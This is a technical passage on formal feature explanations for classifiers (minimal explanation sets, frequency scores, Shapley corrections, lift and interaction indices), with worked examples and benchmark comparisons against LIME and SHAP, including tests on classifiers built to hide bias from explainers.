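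The best defence of the Shapley value is probably that it meets its own standard, which is to give 0 to any feature that never changes the average output. In the example with (1,0,1), x3 does change that average, so it deserves some credit by this standard. Under the null feature axiom of Biradar and colleagues, a feature is instead null if no minimal explanation set contains it. Which standard is better depends on the question. Someone who wants to know why this applicant's score differs from the average has reason to use the Shapley value. But a Shapley value of 0 doesn't show that changing the feature would leave the prediction the same, and a high value doesn't show that changing it, alone or with other features, could change the prediction for this input.

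Marques-Silva and his co-authors, who led the critique, have since proposed keeping the Shapley formula and changing only the characteristic function, so that a set is worth 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it is not. A feature then gets credit in the orders where adding it makes the known features sufficient. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* explains that the result is a form of the Shapley-Shubik index, another measure of voting power.

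For (1,1,1,1), x1 completes a sufficient set in four of the six orders, those in which it comes after x2 or x3. Features x2 and x3 each do so in one order, so the corrected values are 2/3 for x1, 1/6 each for x2 and x3, and 0 for x4. For the regression tree, the corrected values are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, the same as the frequency scores.

The correction works for every model because a feature is relevant exactly when adding it makes at least one insufficient set sufficient. Létoffé and colleagues describe this as a link between Shapley values and logic-based explanations. *The Explanation Game* points out that the new version needs only a test of sufficiency, so it can also work with a sample of the model's behaviour.

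Huang and Marques-Silva argued in 2023 that any score that is 0 for irrelevant features, and only for those, is at least as hard to compute as deciding whether a feature is relevant. This applies to both the corrected Shapley values and the frequency score. However, anyone who has listed all the minimal explanation sets can work out which sets are sufficient, and so can compute both scores without querying the network again.

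### How much do LIME and SHAP disagree with the counts?

Yu and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP with exact frequency scores on 11 tabular datasets with 8 to about 15 features. They used boosted tree models and compared the scores for every test input. They ignored the signs of the LIME and SHAP values and measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau.

| Dataset | LIME and frequency score | SHAP and frequency score |
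|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Appendicitis | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Australian credit | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Cars | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| Compas | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| Heart (Statlog) | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Heart (Hungarian) | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Lending | −0.36 | −0.39 |
| Liver disorders | −0.22 | −0.21 |
| Pima diabetes | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Recidivism | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Averaged over the datasets, tau is about 0.00 for LIME and 0.02 for SHAP, so there is practically no agreement. The complexity of boosted trees doesn't seem to be the reason, because tau was also low, from −0.13 to 0.05, for logistic regressions on two datasets for predicting software defects. On 10 × 10 pixel images, again with boosted trees, agreement was better for SHAP, with tau from 0.24 to 0.48, while LIME ranged from −0.33 to −0.02.

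Yu and colleagues call the LIME and SHAP results "quite erroneous", but their experiment shows only that the rankings disagree. The disagreement would mean LIME and SHAP are wrong if the frequency score were the correct measure of importance, a condition they state in their conclusion. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* later calls the frequency score "unbiased", which also depends on that condition. The score avoids picking one set arbitrarily by counting them all, but it still relies on a choice to weight them equally.

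Some individual cases are easier to judge. In the earlier example of a boosted tree model that predicts income, LIME and SHAP both give weight to the person's family relationship, which is irrelevant to that prediction. This would mislead a user who wanted to know what could change the outcome. For one defendant in the Compas data on reoffending, LIME and the frequency score both rank not being Asian first, while SHAP gives it very little weight. If few defendants in the data are Asian, this may be the effect we saw with employment, where a very common feature value has a low Shapley value even if the prediction depends on it.

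### Classifiers built to hide a bias

Biradar and colleagues ran a test in which the right answer is known in advance. They used a 2020 method by Slack and others for building classifiers that produce misleading LIME and SHAP scores. A trained detector checks whether an input looks like real data. If it does, the classifier predicts from race or gender alone; otherwise it uses a harmless rule based on other features. LIME and SHAP query the model on many artificial inputs, so most of the outputs they use come from the harmless rule.

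The datasets were Compas (6,172 defendants) and German Credit (1,000 loan applicants). The table shows how often each method ranked the sensitive feature first on the test data.

| Sensitive feature and attack | Attacked tool | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, attack on LIME | 0% | 84.5% | 84.5% | 92.1% |
| Race, attack on SHAP | 41.6% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 94.6% |
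| Gender, attack on LIME | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gender, attack on SHAP | 0% | 87% | 87% | 93% |

The counts succeed here because changing race alone can flip the prediction for an input that looks real both before and after the change. Race therefore belongs to every minimal explanation set for such an input. According to Biradar and colleagues, the failures occur on inputs that the detector mistook for artificial ones, so the classifier did use the harmless rule for them.

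The figures for the responsibility index, which seem the best, include ties for first place. In the Compas test against LIME, this index also ranked each of the two harmless features first for 60% of inputs, compared with 16% for the Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices. Those two indices therefore separate race from the harmless features more clearly.

This is better evidence for the counts than the comparison on tabular data, because it doesn't assume that the frequency score is correct. But Slack and others designed the attacks specifically against LIME and SHAP. A fair comparison would also include classifiers designed to distort the counts, for example with rules for inputs that never occur, added to create extra minimal explanation sets.

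## How do counts over many inputs show which features dominate?

A frequency score describes a single prediction. To find which features dominate a network's predictions in general, we have to combine the minimal explanation sets of many inputs. We can *pool* the sets from all the inputs and compute the share of sets that contain the feature, or *average* the feature's frequency scores across the inputs.

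Suppose there are m inputs. Let N(v) be the number of minimal explanation sets for the input v, and Ni(v) the number of those that contain feature i. Then

pooled(i) = (sum of Ni(v) over all inputs) / (sum of N(v) over all inputs)

average(i) = (sum of Ni(v) / N(v) over all inputs) / m

In the one-unit network with features of 0 or 1, x4 has no effect, so the eight combinations of x1, x2 and x3 cover every case.

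| (x1, x2, x3) | Class | Minimal explanation sets | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Score of x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 0 | {1}, {2,3} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (0,0,1) | 0 | {1} | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1,0) | 0 | {1} | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1,1) | 0 | {1} | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0,0) | 0 | {2,3} | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0,1) | 1 | {1,3} | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1,0) | 1 | {1,2} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,1,1) | 1 | {1,2}, {1,3} | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

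Of the ten sets in the pooled list, eight contain x1, four contain x2 and four contain x3, so the pooled scores are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4. Averaging the columns gives 0.8125 for x1 and 0.375 for both x2 and x3, as in the earlier comparison of deletion orders. Both methods give x4 a score of 0. They also rank x1 first, which fits the loan rule because nobody gets the loan without a job. The pooled list also shows which features occur together, which matters for studying interactions between them.

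### When pooling and averaging disagree

The two methods give the same result if every input has the same number of sets. Otherwise, pooling gives more weight to inputs with more sets, which can reverse a ranking.

Consider a model that returns class 1 if a is 1, or if c and at least one of nine other features, d1 to d9, are 1. Take two inputs with a = 1 and c = 0. Each has the single minimal explanation set {a}. A third input has a = 0 and all the other features at 1. It has nine sets, {c,d1} to {c,d9}. The pooled list therefore has 11 sets, of which nine contain c and two contain a:

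| Feature | Pooled score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2/11 = 0.18 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| c | 9/11 = 0.82 | 1/3 = 0.33 |

Pooling ranks c first, although it plays no part in two of the three predictions, while averaging ranks a first. Both calculations are valid, but they measure different probabilities. The average is the chance that a set contains the feature if we randomly pick an input and then one of its sets. The pooled score is the chance that a set contains the feature if we pick it at random from the whole list.

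Averaging seems better for a claim about predictions in general. An input can have many sets just because it has many interchangeable features, as with d1 to d9, and that is a poor reason to give it more influence. Some inputs to the naive Bayes models described earlier had one set, while the average was over 29,000.

Averages are also easier to estimate from a sample than pooled scores. Every frequency score lies between 0 and 1, so the standard error of an average over m randomly chosen inputs is at most 0.5/√m, or 0.025 for 400 inputs. Pooled scores have no such bound, because a few inputs with very long lists can determine the result.

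A third option is to count how often a feature ranks first. Biradar and colleagues did this in their test on biased classifiers, where only one feature was of interest. It works less well for comparing several features, because it ignores all lower ranks and depends on how one treats ties.

### Why split the counts by class?

A count combined across classes hides whether a feature matters for one class but not another. It also mixes sets that fix the feature at different values. In the table, {1} means "unemployed, therefore rejected" and {1,2} means "employed and male, therefore approved", but both add to the count for x1.

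The next table shows average scores for the eight combinations and for a made-up sample of ten employed applicants. Six have the input (1,0,0), like Alice in the earlier example, and four have (1,1,1).

| Inputs | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations | 0.8125 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| – approved (3) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| – rejected (5) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ten applicants | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
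| – approved (4) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| – rejected (6) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For the ten applicants, the combined scores rank employment below the other two features, even though every set for every approval contains it. Most of the applicants are rejected, and the split scores show that employment is never a reason for rejection, because every applicant has a job.

The table also shows how much the ranking depends on the choice of inputs. The network is the same in both halves, but x1 drops from first place to last. Neither ranking is more correct, because the first describes the rule over all possible inputs and the second describes the rule applied to these ten people. An average over test data therefore depends on both the network and the data, and it may not hold for another population.

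Splitting by class removes only some of this dependence. The scores for approvals are the same in both halves, but the scores for rejections still differ because the ten applicants include nobody without a job.

### Group explanations for small networks

Few studies directly test feature counts over many inputs to a neural network. Yu and colleagues and Biradar and colleagues compute their scores for one input at a time. *Abductive Explanations for Groups of Similar Samples*, an anonymous manuscript submitted for peer review, averages scores over several inputs to a network, but only as a baseline for a faster method. Canizales and colleagues count across many images, but they count whole sets instead of individual features. None of these papers pools the sets from many inputs to a network and counts the features in them.

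The method in *Abductive Explanations for Groups of Similar Samples* explains one representative input in place of the whole group. It has four steps:

1. Take a group of inputs that the network assigns to the same class, and average them feature by feature.
2. Check that the network assigns the average input to that class too. If it doesn't, the group is too varied.
3. Give each feature a tolerance, equal to a chosen number δ times its standard deviation within the group.
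4. Find minimal sets of features that guarantee the class as long as each feature in the set stays within its tolerance, whatever values the other features take.

The tolerance in step 4 covers small differences in measurement, such as a blood pressure of 140.1 instead of 140.0. An ordinary minimal explanation set doesn't cover them because it fixes each of its features to a single value. The deletion algorithm still works when each feature in the set is restricted to a range instead.

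The tolerance can change which sets are minimal. Suppose the features of the one-unit network can take any value from 0 to 1, and the input is (1,1,1,1). With a tolerance of 0.1 for every feature, {1,2} and {1,3} are still enough. With a tolerance of 0.2, the score for {1,2} can fall to 2 × 0.8 + 0.8 + 0 − 2 = 0.4, which is below the threshold, so the only minimal set is {1,2,3}. With a tolerance above 0.375, even fixing every feature within its tolerance doesn't guarantee the class, so no minimal set exists. The manuscript states that a set found with a tolerance is also a minimal explanation set for the original input. This example contradicts that claim, because {1,2,3} is sufficient for (1,1,1,1) but not minimal.

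A group explanation can match its members' average feature scores even when its sets aren't valid for every member. For example, the approved applicant (1,1,0,1) has the single set {1,2}, and the approved applicant (1,0,1,1) has the single set {1,3}. Their average scores are 1 for x1 and 0.5 each for x2 and x3. The average applicant, (1, 0.5, 0.5, 1), has both sets when δ = 0, so its scores are the same. But {1,2} doesn't guarantee the second applicant's class.

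The manuscript reports the same limitation in its experiments. The members of each group differed by more than the largest tolerances at which explanation sets still existed, so the sets are not guaranteed to hold for individual members.

### How well did the group scores match?

The experiments used five standard tabular datasets (Diabetes, Glass, Leaf, Parkinsons and Wine) and synthetic datasets with 10 to 25 features. The networks had two hidden layers of ten ReLUs each. The experiments used Marabou, a complete verifier for neural networks, to resolve the queries, and the MARCO algorithm to list all the sets.

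For each group, the manuscript compares several rankings with each member's weighted frequency scores. The table shows the Spearman correlation, averaged over ten groups, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. For the group method, it gives the range across ten values of δ from 0 to 0.18.

| Dataset | Average of members' scores | Group method | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
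| Diabetes | 0.73 | 0.68–0.72 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Glass | 0.56 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Leaf | 0.82 | 0.82–0.86 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Parkinsons | 0.91 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Wine | 0.85 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Synthetic | 0.75 | 0.64–0.67 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The group method matched the members' rankings about as well as averaging did, except on the synthetic data, where it barely beat SHAP. Averaging gave the smaller error in the scores on every dataset.

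The tolerance made little difference. With δ = 0, the method explains the average input, and on Leaf, Wine and the synthetic data this gave the highest correlation of all the values tested. The good results therefore seem to come from grouping similar inputs.

The comparison with SHAP and LIME has the same weakness as the one by Yu and colleagues, because it treats the members' frequency scores as the truth. The results do show that one calculation on an average input can approximate the frequency scores of similar inputs.

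The group method's main advantage is speed. On datasets with ten features, listing every set for one input took 183 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1,384 seconds. At that rate, the 400 inputs mentioned above would take about 20 hours. Explaining a group took well under 100 seconds, whether it had 3 members or 20, while the time for averaging grew in proportion to the group's size.

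A standard deviation more than seven times the mean implies that a few inputs took most of the time. The manuscript attributes this to inputs with huge numbers of minimal explanation sets. But ten features allow at most 252, so slow queries may also have contributed. Anyone who skips the slow inputs should report it, because an average over the fast ones may describe a different kind of prediction.

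The manuscript also claims to be the first study of this type of group explanation, as far as its authors know. *Common abductive explanations in first order logic* (Rouveirol, Soldano and colleagues, 2025) does look for explanations shared by a group of examples with the same label, but its examples are successful sequences of play in a card game, described by logical rules, and it doesn't explain neural networks.

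### Counting whole sets

Before formal methods could handle many networks, some researchers looked for general patterns by comparing explanations across inputs. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) introduced sufficient input subsets for networks that process text, images and DNA. The method replaces features with their average values one at a time, each time choosing the one whose replacement lowers the output least. It then restores features, starting with the most recently replaced, until the output is high enough for the original decision. The restored features form one subset, and the method sets them aside and repeats the search with the rest.

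Carter and colleagues then cluster the subsets from many inputs to find patterns that the network uses repeatedly. Clustering can group similar subsets, such as different phrases praising a beer's smell, that a count of word positions would treat as unrelated.

Counting features in these subsets would not give frequency scores, however, because the subsets for an input never overlap, so each feature can appear in only one of them. For the loan applicant (1,1,1,1), the minimal explanation sets {1,2} and {1,3} share x1. If we replace missing features with 0, the method finds one of these sets and then stops, because the remaining features are not enough for approval. Then x1 and either x2 or x3 would each have a count of one, so the counts would not show that x1 is in both sets.

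Canizales and colleagues study much larger vision models and count how many images each set of concepts is an explanation for. They count separately for each *behaviour*, such as all the images of cats that the model classifies correctly, or all the trucks that it mistakes for something else. In each of the four behaviours they examined most closely, five or fewer sets covered every image with at least one method of erasing concepts. The most common sets were also mostly the same in two random halves of the images.

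Each set applied to a much smaller share of the images when the images covered several behaviours. This supports splitting the counts by behaviour. Part of the drop is expected, though, because a set that explains every correctly classified cat and nothing else will cover only half of a collection that is half cats.

The search method also affects these counts. Some images had thousands of sets, too many to list completely. One search procedure tests every set found for any image on all the other images, which helps it find sets that many images share. Another considers only sets of one or two concepts. Canizales and colleagues conclude that short sets apply to more images than long ones, but their search was also more thorough for short sets.

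Still, the counts can help people notice strange behaviour. For satellite images of annual crops, {fairy} and {coal} were among the five sets that applied to the most images. Either the model relies on something unexpected, or its internal representation of "fairy" doesn't match what people mean by the word. Either possibility is a reason to investigate before trusting the explanation.

### Rules for a graph network

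Minimal explanation sets can also be turned into rules that predict which class the model will assign. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* does this for simple graph convolution, a model that combines the features of neighbouring nodes and then applies a linear classifier. Because the model is linear, finding a minimal explanation set doesn't require a solver. In a citation network, the nodes are research papers and the features are the words they contain.

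The method computes one set for each paper. It then records facts such as "the set contains the word 'neural' from a paper one citation away", without identifying that paper. A decision tree learns to predict the class the model assigns from these facts, and each path through the tree becomes a rule.

The table compares the result with LogicXGNN, another method for extracting rules. Agreement is the share of test nodes for which the rules give the same class as the model.

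| Citation network | Rules from explanation sets | Agreement | LogicXGNN rules | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77 | 90.7% | 318 | 78.6% |
| Citeseer | 72 | 83.5% | 445 | 76.6% |
| PubMed | 31 | 99.9% | 153 | 69.7% |

The comparison gives the new method an advantage unrelated to the quality of its rules, because the decision tree receives information that already depends on the model's prediction. To apply a rule to a new paper, we first need the paper's explanation set, and computing that set requires the prediction. High agreement therefore shows that the sets differ between classes, but not that the rules could replace the model.

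The rules also lack the formal guarantee that the individual sets have. Because the method computes only one set per paper, the rules can depend on the order in which it deletes features.

### One set of features for the whole model

One can also look directly for a small set of features that determines most of a model's predictions. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, define the *relevance* of a set K as the probability that the model gives the same class to a random input and to a second input that has the same values on K but random values elsewhere.

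For the loan rule with all combinations equally likely, the relevance of K = {1} is the probability that two inputs with the same x1 get the same class. If x1 is 0, both are rejected, so the probability is 1. If x1 is 1, each is approved with probability 3/4, so they get the same class with probability 9/16 + 1/16 = 0.625. The average of 1 and 0.625 is 0.8125, which equals the average frequency score of x1 only by coincidence. The same calculation gives 0.5625 for {2} or {3}, 0.875 for {1,2} or {1,3}, 0.625 for {2,3}, and 1 for {1,2,3}.

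Koriche and Bounia's algorithm relies on a formula for relevance. Write the two classes as −1 and +1, and let m be the model's average output once we know the features in K. Given those features, the two inputs are independent, so the expected product of their outputs is m². The product is 1 when the classes match and −1 when they don't, which gives

relevance(K) = (1 + average of m²) / 2

The algorithm estimates this quantity by querying the model, without access to its internals. With a chosen probability, it returns a set whose relevance is within a chosen distance of the best possible for its size.

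Koriche and Bounia tested the algorithm on networks with one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs, using nine datasets with 8 to 20 yes-or-no features. The algorithm found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for a method that adds one feature at a time. With a limit of five features, a run took between 4 and 41 minutes on the five datasets with reported times, while the simpler method needed less than a second. The simpler method's sets were nearly as good, with relevance at most 0.018 below the best possible.

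For the Compas data on reoffending, the best three features were whether the defendant is over 31, whether they are under 25, and whether they have more than two prior offences. This set had a relevance of 0.862, so two random defendants who match on all three features get different predictions about 14% of the time.

Relevance is measured for the features as a group, so there is no need to choose between pooling and averaging. But it gives no guarantee for any single prediction, and the definition used here assumes that the features are independent. That assumption fails for age over 31 and age under 25, so some of the inputs behind that figure describe a person who is both.

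### Features that no input needs

A set with a relevance of 1 determines the class of every possible input. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) prove that every model whose output is not constant has exactly one minimal set of this kind. A single prediction, by contrast, can have thousands of minimal explanation sets. The deletion algorithm finds the model's one minimal set regardless of the order in which it tests the features. For the loan rule, this set is {1,2,3}.

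The features outside this set are *globally redundant*, meaning they belong to no minimal explanation set for any input. Bassan and colleagues also prove that every other feature is necessary for at least one input. So a feature with a frequency score above 0 for one input must score exactly 1 for some input, possibly a different one.

Suppose feature i belongs to a minimal explanation set S for an input x. Since S is minimal, the other features in S don't guarantee the class by themselves, so some input z matches x on those features but has a different class. Let y be z with feature i changed to its value in x. Then y matches x on all of S, so it has the same class as x. But z differs from y only in feature i and has a different class, so every minimal explanation set for y must include i.

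In the table of eight inputs, x2 scores 1/2 for (1,1,1) but 1 for (1,1,0). Feature x4 scores 0 for all eight inputs, so it is globally redundant.

The argument only works if y is a permitted input. It works for the whole feature space and for a box of the same size around every input, but can fail if constraints rule out some combinations of values.

The result also gives a test for redundancy that doesn't require listing any sets. We can use a solver to look for two inputs that differ only in feature i and receive different classes. If no such pair exists, the feature is redundant. Bassan and colleagues show that, for ReLU networks, this question is as hard in the worst case as an ordinary verification query. Deciding whether a feature is irrelevant for one particular input is believed to be harder.

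A score of 0 over a sample of inputs is much weaker evidence of redundancy, since the inputs that need the feature may be rare or missing from the sample. If all the applicants in a sample are unemployed men, x2 and x3 both score 0, even though the loan rule uses both. A feature that is not redundant may still matter very little, because one input that needs it is enough to make it non-redundant.

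## What do features that appear together say about interactions?

Two features *co-occur* when the same minimal explanation set contains both. Once we have listed the sets, we can count the co-occurring pairs without further queries. These counts could show how features work together, which scores for single features cannot.

If two features appear in the same set, the natural reading is that the guarantee depends on both. If they appear in alternative sets but never together, each may be able to replace the other. For the approved applicant (1,1,1,1), the sets {1,2} and {1,3} suggest that approval requires employment and a second condition, which either being male or owning property can meet.

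### Lift

Features that appear in many sets will often meet by chance. *Lift*, a measure that retailers use to find products that customers buy together, corrects for this:

lift(i, j) = (share of sets with both i and j) / (share with i × share with j)

A lift of 1 means the two features appear in the same set as often as they would if they appeared independently. A higher lift means they appear together more often than that, and a lift of 0 means they never appear together. The next table shows lifts calculated from the ten sets for the eight combinations of x1, x2 and x3 in the one-unit network.

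| Predictions | Sets | Lift of x2 and x3 | Lift of x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | {1,2} twice, {1,3} twice | 0 | 1 |
| Class 0 | {1} four times, {2,3} twice | 3 | 0 |
| Both classes | all ten | 1.25 | 0.625 |

For class 1, x2 and x3 are each in half of the sets but never in the same one. For class 0, each is in a third of the sets, always with the other, so the lift is (1/3) / (1/3 × 1/3) = 3. Pooling the classes gives a lift of 0.2 / (0.4 × 0.4) = 1.25, which looks like a weak tendency to appear together and hides the opposite patterns in the two classes.

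The pattern reverses between the classes because negating an "or" produces an "and". The loan rule, "x1 and (x2 or x3)", fails if x1 is false, or if x2 and x3 are both false. Two features that can replace each other in explanations of one class therefore have to appear together in explanations of the other, so whether two features "work together" depends on the class.

### What lift misses

x1 and x2 have a lift of 1 for class 1, although {1,2} needs both. The reason is that x1 is in every set, so knowing that a set contains x1 tells us nothing about whether it contains x2. The same happens with any feature that is in every set, which means that lift cannot detect the partners of the most dominant features. The plain share of sets that contain both, here 1/2, does not have this problem and is worth reporting alongside the lift.

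Rare features cause the opposite problem. The maximum lift is 1 divided by the larger of the two features' shares, so two features that appear together in one set out of 1,000, and in no other set, have a lift of 1,000.

A lift of 1 is not always the right neutral point either. In the "at least two of three" example from Huang and colleagues, the sets are {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}. Each pair has a lift of (1/3) / (2/3 × 2/3) = 0.75, even though the three features play identical roles. When set size is limited, including one feature leaves fewer places for others, which pushes the lift below 1.

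That example also shows that two features can both depend on each other and replace each other for the same input. x1 and x2 appear together in {1,2}, but x2 can also replace x1 in {1,3}, which gives {2,3}. A direct test for substitution is to look for two minimal explanation sets that differ only by a swap of the two features. x2 and x3 pass this test for the approved applicant, since replacing x2 with x3 turns {1,2} into {1,3}. For a rejected applicant with the sets {1} and {2,3}, x1 and x2 fail the test even though they never appear together, because x2 can replace x1 only together with x3.

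### Do features in the same set always need each other?

Epidemiologists have long studied a similar question, whether two exposures belong to the same "sufficient cause" of a disease. In Kenneth Rothman's model, a disease occurs when every component of some sufficient cause is present. *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures* (VanderWeele and Richardson, 2012) treats minimal sufficient causes as prime implicants, the same logical objects as minimal explanation sets. It proves that when two exposures share such a set, this is weaker evidence that both are needed together than it seems.

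One of their examples, rewritten as a classifier, returns class 1 if x2 and x3 differ or if all three features are 1. For (1,1,1), the minimal explanation sets are {1,2} and {1,3}, exactly as in the loan example. But x1 and x2 are never needed at the same time:

- If x3 is 1, changing x1 changes the class, but changing x2 does not.
- If x3 is 0, changing x2 changes the class, but changing x1 does not.

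The set {1,2} contains both features only because it has to cover both values of x3. In the loan rule, by contrast, changing either x1 or x2 when x3 is 0 leads to rejection, so the approval needs both at once.

VanderWeele and Richardson call a group of features *irreducible* if every list of sufficient causes that reproduces the outcomes includes a cause containing the whole group. They prove that a group is irreducible exactly when, for some setting of the other features, the outcome occurs with the group at its given values but does not occur if any single member is changed. This is hard to check in people because nobody can observe the same person under every combination of exposures. With a network that takes yes-or-no features, we can run any combination. For a pair of features, we can also give a solver three copies of the network and have it search for a setting of the other features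 where the network predicts the original class, but changing either feature of the pair changes the prediction.

Models in which every feature has a fixed worst value, such as the one-unit network, always pass this test, because every member of a minimal explanation set is needed when all the features outside the set take their worst values. A network with hidden layers may fail it, so a high lift there is a reason to run the test but cannot replace it.

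### Co-occurrence without statistical interaction

In statistics, features interact if the score cannot be written as a sum of terms that each depend on one feature. The score of the one-unit network, 2x1 + x2 + x3 − 2, is such a sum, so its features do not interact. Raising x2 from 0 to 1, for example, adds 1 to the score whatever the other features are. Yet x2 and x3 have a lift of 3 for class 0.

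Features appear together because of the classification threshold. A minimal explanation set describes what keeps the class the same, and the class can depend on several contributions together even if they simply add up. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural additive models have, by construction, no feature interactions in their scores. These models still have minimal explanation sets with several members. The rules in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* also join words with "and", although the underlying model's scores are linear.

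Co-occurrence doesn't prove an interaction in the score, and features can also interact without appearing together in any minimal explanation set. For example, suppose the score is 2x1 + x1x2 − 1 and the class is 1 if the score is at least 0.5. The term x1x2 is a statistical interaction, but x1 alone determines the class, because the score is −1 if x1 is 0 and at least 1 if x1 is 1. The only minimal explanation set for every input is therefore {1}, so x2 never appears in one.

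Epidemiology makes a similar distinction. *Testing for Mechanistic Interactions in Long-Term Follow-Up Studies* reserves the term "mechanistic interaction" for factors in the same causal mechanism, and questions whether a larger-than-expected combined effect is enough to establish one. *Evaluating synergistic effects among multiple factors in disease causation* notes that, in Rothman's model, membership of the same mechanism also gives no measure of strength. Lift has the same limitation, because it measures how strongly two features' memberships are associated, and two features with a high lift may still make very little difference to the score.

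### "And" and "exclusive or"

Different kinds of interaction can produce the same sets at a single input. For example, "x1 and x2" can have the same sets as "x1 exclusive or x2", which is 1 if exactly one of the features is 1.

| Input | Sets for "and" | Sets for "exclusive or" |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | {1,2} | {1,2} |
| (1,0) | {2} | {1,2} |
| (0,1) | {1} | {1,2} |
| (0,0) | {1}, {2} | {1,2} |

At (1,1), both models have only the set {1,2}, and changing either feature alone changes the class. When both features change, the "and" model moves from class 1 to class 0, while the "exclusive or" model keeps its original class. The sets don't show this difference because contrastive sets include only the smallest changes that alter the class.

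The two models can be distinguished only by the other inputs. Under "exclusive or", every set for every input contains both features, so the lift is 1. Yet the interaction is about as strong as an interaction can be, since knowing one feature alone doesn't help predict the class if all four inputs are equally likely.

### Measuring interaction in the output

Other methods measure interactions from the network's output instead of from sets. Integrated Hessians, introduced by Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, extends Integrated Gradients, which gives each feature credit by adding up the output's derivative along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the input x. That credit is itself a function of the input, so the same method can measure how much feature j affects the credit of feature i. For two different features, the result is

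Γij(x) = (xi − x′i)(xj − x′j) × ∫∫ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) / ∂xi∂xj dα dβ

with α and β each running from 0 to 1. The second derivative measures how the effect of one feature changes with the other. For the plain sum in the one-unit network, it is zero for every pair, so Integrated Hessians finds no interaction.

The method also distinguishes the two models above at (1,1). If we write "and" as the smooth function x1x2 and use (0,0) as the baseline, the second derivative is 1 and Γ12 is 1/4. If we write "exclusive or" as x1 + x2 − 2x1x2, the second derivative is −2 and Γ12 is −1/2. The negative sign reflects that each feature raises the output by itself but the two cancel when both are on. Janizek and colleagues show the same negative interaction in a trained network, where Integrated Gradients gives the features the same credits at (0,0) and (1,1).

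ReLU networks consist of linear pieces, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth curve of almost the same shape, without retraining the network. The resulting interaction values describe the smoothed network, whereas minimal explanation sets describe the original one.

The *Shapley interaction index* does not need derivatives. It uses the same function v(S) as the Shapley value and averages the quantity

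v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

over the sets S without i and j, with weights that depend only on the size of S. A positive value means that the two features add more together than separately. SHAP interaction values apply the same idea to split a prediction into main effects and pairwise effects, as *IMEX Interaction-Based Model Explanation* (2026) describes.

For the approved applicant (1,1,1,1), we use the same average classes as for the Shapley value. The interaction between x2 and x3 is −1/8 if x1 is unknown and −1/4 if it is known. The index is the average of these, −3/16, so the two features partly duplicate each other. For x1 and x2, the index is slightly positive, at 1/16, while their lift was an uninformative 1.

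For Alice, whom the classifier rejects, the index of x2 and x3 is +3/16 if v measures the chance of rejection and −3/16 if it measures the chance of approval. The interaction is the same for both applicants, and we call it an "or" or an "and" depending on which class we are explaining.

These calculations use the predicted class as the output. If they used the score before the threshold instead, the index would be zero for every pair, as it is for Integrated Hessians. Much of the apparent disagreement between co-occurrence and output-based measures therefore comes from comparing a class with a score, and a fair comparison should use the same output for both.

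Computing the index requires many averages. *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* (2025) shows that an index whose weights depend only on set sizes can be calculated from a limited number of expected outputs, such as 57 for a pair among 20 features. Each expected output can be hard to compute exactly for a network. Janizek and colleagues estimated the index by sampling, but still expected it to take about 1,000 hours for all pairs of 500 features on 1,000 inputs.

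An output-based measure is useful for studying how features combine because it has a sign and a size. In one of Janizek and colleagues' examples, a language model rates "this movie was not bad" as positive, and the words "not" and "bad" have a positive interaction even though "bad" is negative by itself. A minimal explanation set could contain both words but could not show that one reverses the effect of the other. But the interaction value depends on a baseline or on assumed probabilities, and it doesn't guarantee that fixing the two words would preserve the rating. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) falls between the two approaches because it assigns output-based relevance to logical formulas such as "feature i and feature j".

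### Counting groups in attribution scores

Vouk, Guid and Robnik-Šikonja (2023), in *Feature construction using explanations of individual predictions*, count how often groups of features occur across many explanations to find promising combinations for simpler models, but they build the groups from attribution scores. For each input, they rescale the absolute scores to sum to 1, then take the largest ones until their total passes a threshold. The features with those scores form a group.

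Their worked example has six yes-or-no features. The class is x2 AND x3 when x1 is 0, and x4 AND x5 when x1 is 1. x6 has no effect. They trained a small neural network on 2,000 inputs and used IME, a method related to SHAP, to explain its predictions for the 489 inputs in class 1.

| Threshold | Groups, with number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | {2,3}: 249; {4,5}: 237; {1,2,3}: 3 |
| 0.7 | {1,2,3}: 187; {1,4,5}: 180; {2,3}: 65; {4,5}: 57 |
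| 0.8 | {1,2,3}: 187; {1,4,5}: 180; other groups of three from x2 to x5: 122 |

The groups recover the structure of the rule well, but they change with the threshold. At a threshold of 0.6, x1 almost disappears from the groups, even though {2,3} alone doesn't guarantee the prediction, because x1 could be 1.

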